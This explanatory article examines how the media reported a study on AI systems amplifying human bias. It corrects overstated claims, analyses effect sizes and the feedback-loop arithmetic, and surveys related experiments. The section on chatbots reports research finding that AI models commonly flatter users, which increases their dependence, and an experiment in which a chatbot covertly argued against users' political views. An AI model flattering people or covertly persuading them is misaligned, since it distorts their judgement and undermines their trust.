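The Affective Brain Lab's press list has one item about the study, a Science Daily story of 18 December 2024. A month earlier, the lab's research on web browsing, which linked poor mental health to negative content online, had received seven news reports in two days, including ones in The Sunday Times, The Telegraph and the Daily Mail. The list leaves out reports in The Debrief, TUN and L'Indipendente, so the real gap in coverage may be smaller. But those are small outlets, and the list has no national newspaper report of the AI study.

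Most headlines described AI as amplifying human bias. *New Study Shows AI Systems Are Making Humans More Biased* (Shteriova, 2025), an article on the technology site Website Planet, went further, because "are making" suggests that people at large are already changing. The study measured a change in online volunteers during a single session. None of the English headlines mentions that accurate AI made people more accurate, though TUN, The Debrief and Shteriova all mention it in the body of their articles.

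These three reports also leave out the most important number, the 6.4-point rise in how often people called the faces sad before they saw the network's answer. TUN and The Debrief describe the rise without a figure. Shteriova gives five other percentages, including the 32.72% rate at which people switched to the network's answer. A reader could easily conclude from that figure that a third of the participants had taken on the network's bias.

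The coverage also contains smaller errors. Shteriova says the test with false labels was part of the Stable Diffusion experiment, but it was part of the face experiment. The Debrief says the researchers found many examples of real-world consequences, but all their results come from online tasks. TUN and Shteriova both write that AI can leave people "more prejudiced". That word suits the experiment with pictures of financial managers, but not the face and dot experiments, where bias meant only a systematic error.

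### How much more biased?

In the release, Glickman said that biased AI systems can alter people's beliefs, in areas from social judgement to basic perception, and that accurate ones can improve people's judgement. He therefore called it vital to make AI systems "as unbiased and as accurate as possible". TUN also quotes Sharot as saying that algorithm developers "have a great responsibility" in designing these systems, a remark The Debrief omits.

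The results support both of Glickman's points. In the table, Cohen's d is the average change divided by the typical spread in people's scores. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | What the AI did | Change in people | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Called 65% of arrays sad | 6.4 points more "sad" answers | 0.84 |
| Dots, one block | Overestimated by 25 points | Estimates 2.0 points higher | 0.28 |
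| Dots, five blocks | Overestimated by 25 points | Bias of 5.0 points | 0.72 |
| Financial managers | Showed 85% White men | White men chosen more often, by 7.0 points relative to the control group | 0.46 |
| Dots, one block | Gave the correct answer | Errors 1.55 points smaller | 0.32 |
| Dots, five blocks | Gave the correct answer | Errors 3.55 points smaller | 0.64 |

Only the face result is large by this convention. The result for financial managers is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. The claim that AI makes people more biased needs qualifying, because the AI has to be biased and the average shift in these tasks was between 2 and 7 points. The AI systems were also strongly biased, and less biased systems might have had a smaller effect.

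### The snowball

The release's "potential snowball effect" implies a bias that grows with each pass through the loop, but the face experiment completed the loop only once and the other two experiments never did. Glickman and Sharot nevertheless write in their discussion that they "further demonstrated a bias feedback loop" with Stable Diffusion. That experiment tested only the second half of the loop, from AI to people, because nobody fed the participants' choices back to the system.

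Their figures do show what further growth would require. After one round:

New bias = old bias × A × S

where A is the number of times the network multiplies the bias and S is the share of the network's bias that people take on. In the face experiment, the network turned a bias of 3.1 points into 15.3, so A was about 5. By the last block people had moved 11.5 points from their baseline, so S was about 0.75. The bias therefore grew almost fourfold.

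The bias keeps growing only while A × S is greater than 1, and A cannot stay at 5. A network that calls every array sad has the maximum bias of 50 points, so a second round starting from 11.5 points could multiply the bias by at most 4.3. A also depends on noise, since a network trained on nearly clean labels did not amplify their bias at all. People who have learned from a consistent network may give more consistent answers, which would lower A further. But people's bias was still rising when the experiment ended, so S might have gone above 0.75. Glickman and Sharot have put their data online, so someone could test this by training a second network on the answers of the last group, who judged 15,000 arrays in total.

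Outside the laboratory, people and AI systems influence one another in mixed groups, and not all early evidence on these groups shows a snowball effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues on networks whose members revised stories. AI-only populations lost diversity, while mixed ones balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. However, it also cites research on recommendation systems, where feedback can make people's choices more alike and popular items even more popular. None of these outcomes is bias in Glickman and Sharot's sense, because a group can hold diverse opinions and still be wrong on average.

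### Women's performance

TUN's summary says that people who interact with biased AI are more likely to underestimate women's performance, and The Debrief makes a similar claim. The paper's main text contains no such experiment, but it refers to a controlled supplementary experiment on a social judgement, which is presumably the source of the claim.

The reports differ on what this experiment found. Later in its report, TUN describes participants as overestimating men's abilities, and Shteriova and Chip Chick also mention only men. Someone can overrate men while judging women correctly, so these are different errors. Shteriova and Chip Chick add that the researchers deliberately made the AI system gender-biased, so the experiment, like the one with dots, tested how a biased system affects people, not how it acquires the bias. None of the four reports gives an effect size, so this claim is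 harder to judge than the one about financial managers, although TUN puts the two in the same sentence.

Other research makes such an effect plausible. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants made judgements about men and women, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations. The recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes for some people and challenged them for others. In a replication that aimed for 96 people per group, the two kinds of advice pulled judgements in opposite directions. The effect was very large (a partial η² of 0.61, meaning it explained 61% of the variation not explained by other factors). But people made these judgements with the AI's help, so they may have followed the advice without learning anything from it. The reversal also suggests that an AI system can weaken a stereotype as well as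 strengthen it.

### Claims the paper does not support

Later retellings added claims about what the study found. In *The AI Mirror*, a UX Magazine article for designers, Bukengolts writes that the more people used the system, "the more certain they felt". Participants in the dots experiment did rate their confidence, which averaged 0.56 before they saw any algorithm, but the study's main text does not report that it rose afterward.

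Bukengolts also writes that people trusted the AI more than other humans, "especially when it was wrong". People did change their answers more often for the AI, but the study's main text doesn't compare how often they did so when it was right and when it was wrong. Bukengolts credits the improvement in people's judgement to "an honest, transparent system", but the accurate algorithm was a fixed rule that the experimenters passed off as a trained AI. Other parts of the article are sound, including the point that people still picked up the bias, though less of it, when they thought the AI's answers came from a person.

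The idea that AI inflates confidence has some support in other research. Eric Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes a Wharton School paper in which people who uncritically adopted AI answers became more confident. They were also more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Bukengolts may have described a real effect but credited it to the wrong study.

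### After the AI has gone

Glickman and Sharot left open how long an AI-induced bias lasts. In the experiment on financial managers, people made their final choices after the images were no longer shown, but in the same session. The most direct evidence on this comes from Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which Scientific American covered in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*.

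Participants judged whether images of dark and light cells showed an invented disease, based on which colour was more common. A simulated AI advised some of them. It was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of the images it got wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. Everyone then judged 25 more images without the AI. The people who had used it earlier still misjudged 18% of the images with the 40/60 split, compared with 5% in the other group. They also leaned in the direction of the AI's errors on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never advised them on.

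A third experiment, with 197 people, showed even less recovery. The error rate on the misleading images was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute had expected people who first did the task alone to be better protected, but they were not. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the AI. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

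Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their evidence covers a much shorter time, because the second phase came straight after the first. Sessions in their later experiment with the same number of images took about 14 minutes on average. Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist, told Scientific American that the design was "almost flawless" as psychology but had very limited implications for physicians, since the study involved neither trained professionals nor approved diagnostic software.

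Vicente and Matute have also tested the remedy that Glickman and Sharot proposed, making people aware that AI may be biased. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), they told one group of students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no information. While the AI was advising them, the groups misjudged 13%, 20% and 29% of the misleading images, respectively. Later, without the AI's advice, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these later differences were not statistically significant.

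The students who received no information made the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong (22%, when the true figure was about 17%), yet they followed its bad advice most. Evidently, knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough for people to resist them. In a second experiment, a more general warning reduced the bias people acquired. In a third, people who had used the AI made more errors than people who had worked without it, despite the warning.

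### Conversations with chatbots

None of the three main experiments involved conversation, so the results may not apply to chatbots, which can argue with users, flatter them and adapt to them.

Flattery is the best studied of these. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, reports that Cheng and colleagues found in *Science* in 2026 that leading AI models commonly flatter or agree with the user. Such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, and made them trust and depend on the AI more. As in the face experiment, the AI's output affected people's later judgement. But the network in that experiment gave everyone the same slant, whereas a flattering chatbot starts from each user's own view.

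In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues propose that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs as a conversation goes on. The user's views shape the chatbot's replies, which confirm the user's views. Because this loop needs no retraining, it could run much faster than the one in the face experiment. The paper offers a theoretical framework to explain risks to people vulnerable to mental illness, and doesn't establish how often ordinary users are affected.

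The largest test of slow influence by a chatbot, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), found very little effect among 3,160 people. The chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

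This result counts against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change people's politics over a few weeks, but it doesn't contradict the face experiment. People often want to defend their political opinions, and friends and news sources reinforce them, unlike judgements about faces. Participants in the face experiment also saw the network's judgement 300 times in one session, while the chatbot could affect an opinion only when the relevant topic came up. The chatbot study measured stated opinions about a policy, and the face experiment measured the error rate on a balanced set of pictures, so a 1-point shift in the former can't be compared directly with a 6-point shift in the latter.

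The hiring experiment that the University of Washington described is closer to Glickman and Sharot's work, but it tested how biased advice affects a decision, not whether people learn the bias and apply it on their own.

### Replication and criticism

As of early December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published an attempt to repeat the face experiment, and there appears to be no published critique with a reply from Glickman and Sharot. They repeated some of their own results with new participants, in the dots and financial manager experiments. Other laboratories' experiments support the general idea that people absorb bias from AI, but they use different tasks and mostly simulated AI systems. None tests the most distinctive result, that people learned a bias from a network trained on human answers but not from other people.

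Glickman and Sharot write that the possibility that biased AI makes people more biased "has not yet been empirically tested". But Vicente and Matute had published a test of it 14 months earlier, which Glickman and Sharot do not cite. The two projects probably overlapped, since Glickman and Sharot were already paying participants before April 2022. Their own contribution was to trace a bias from people into a network and back, and to compare the network's influence with that of other people.
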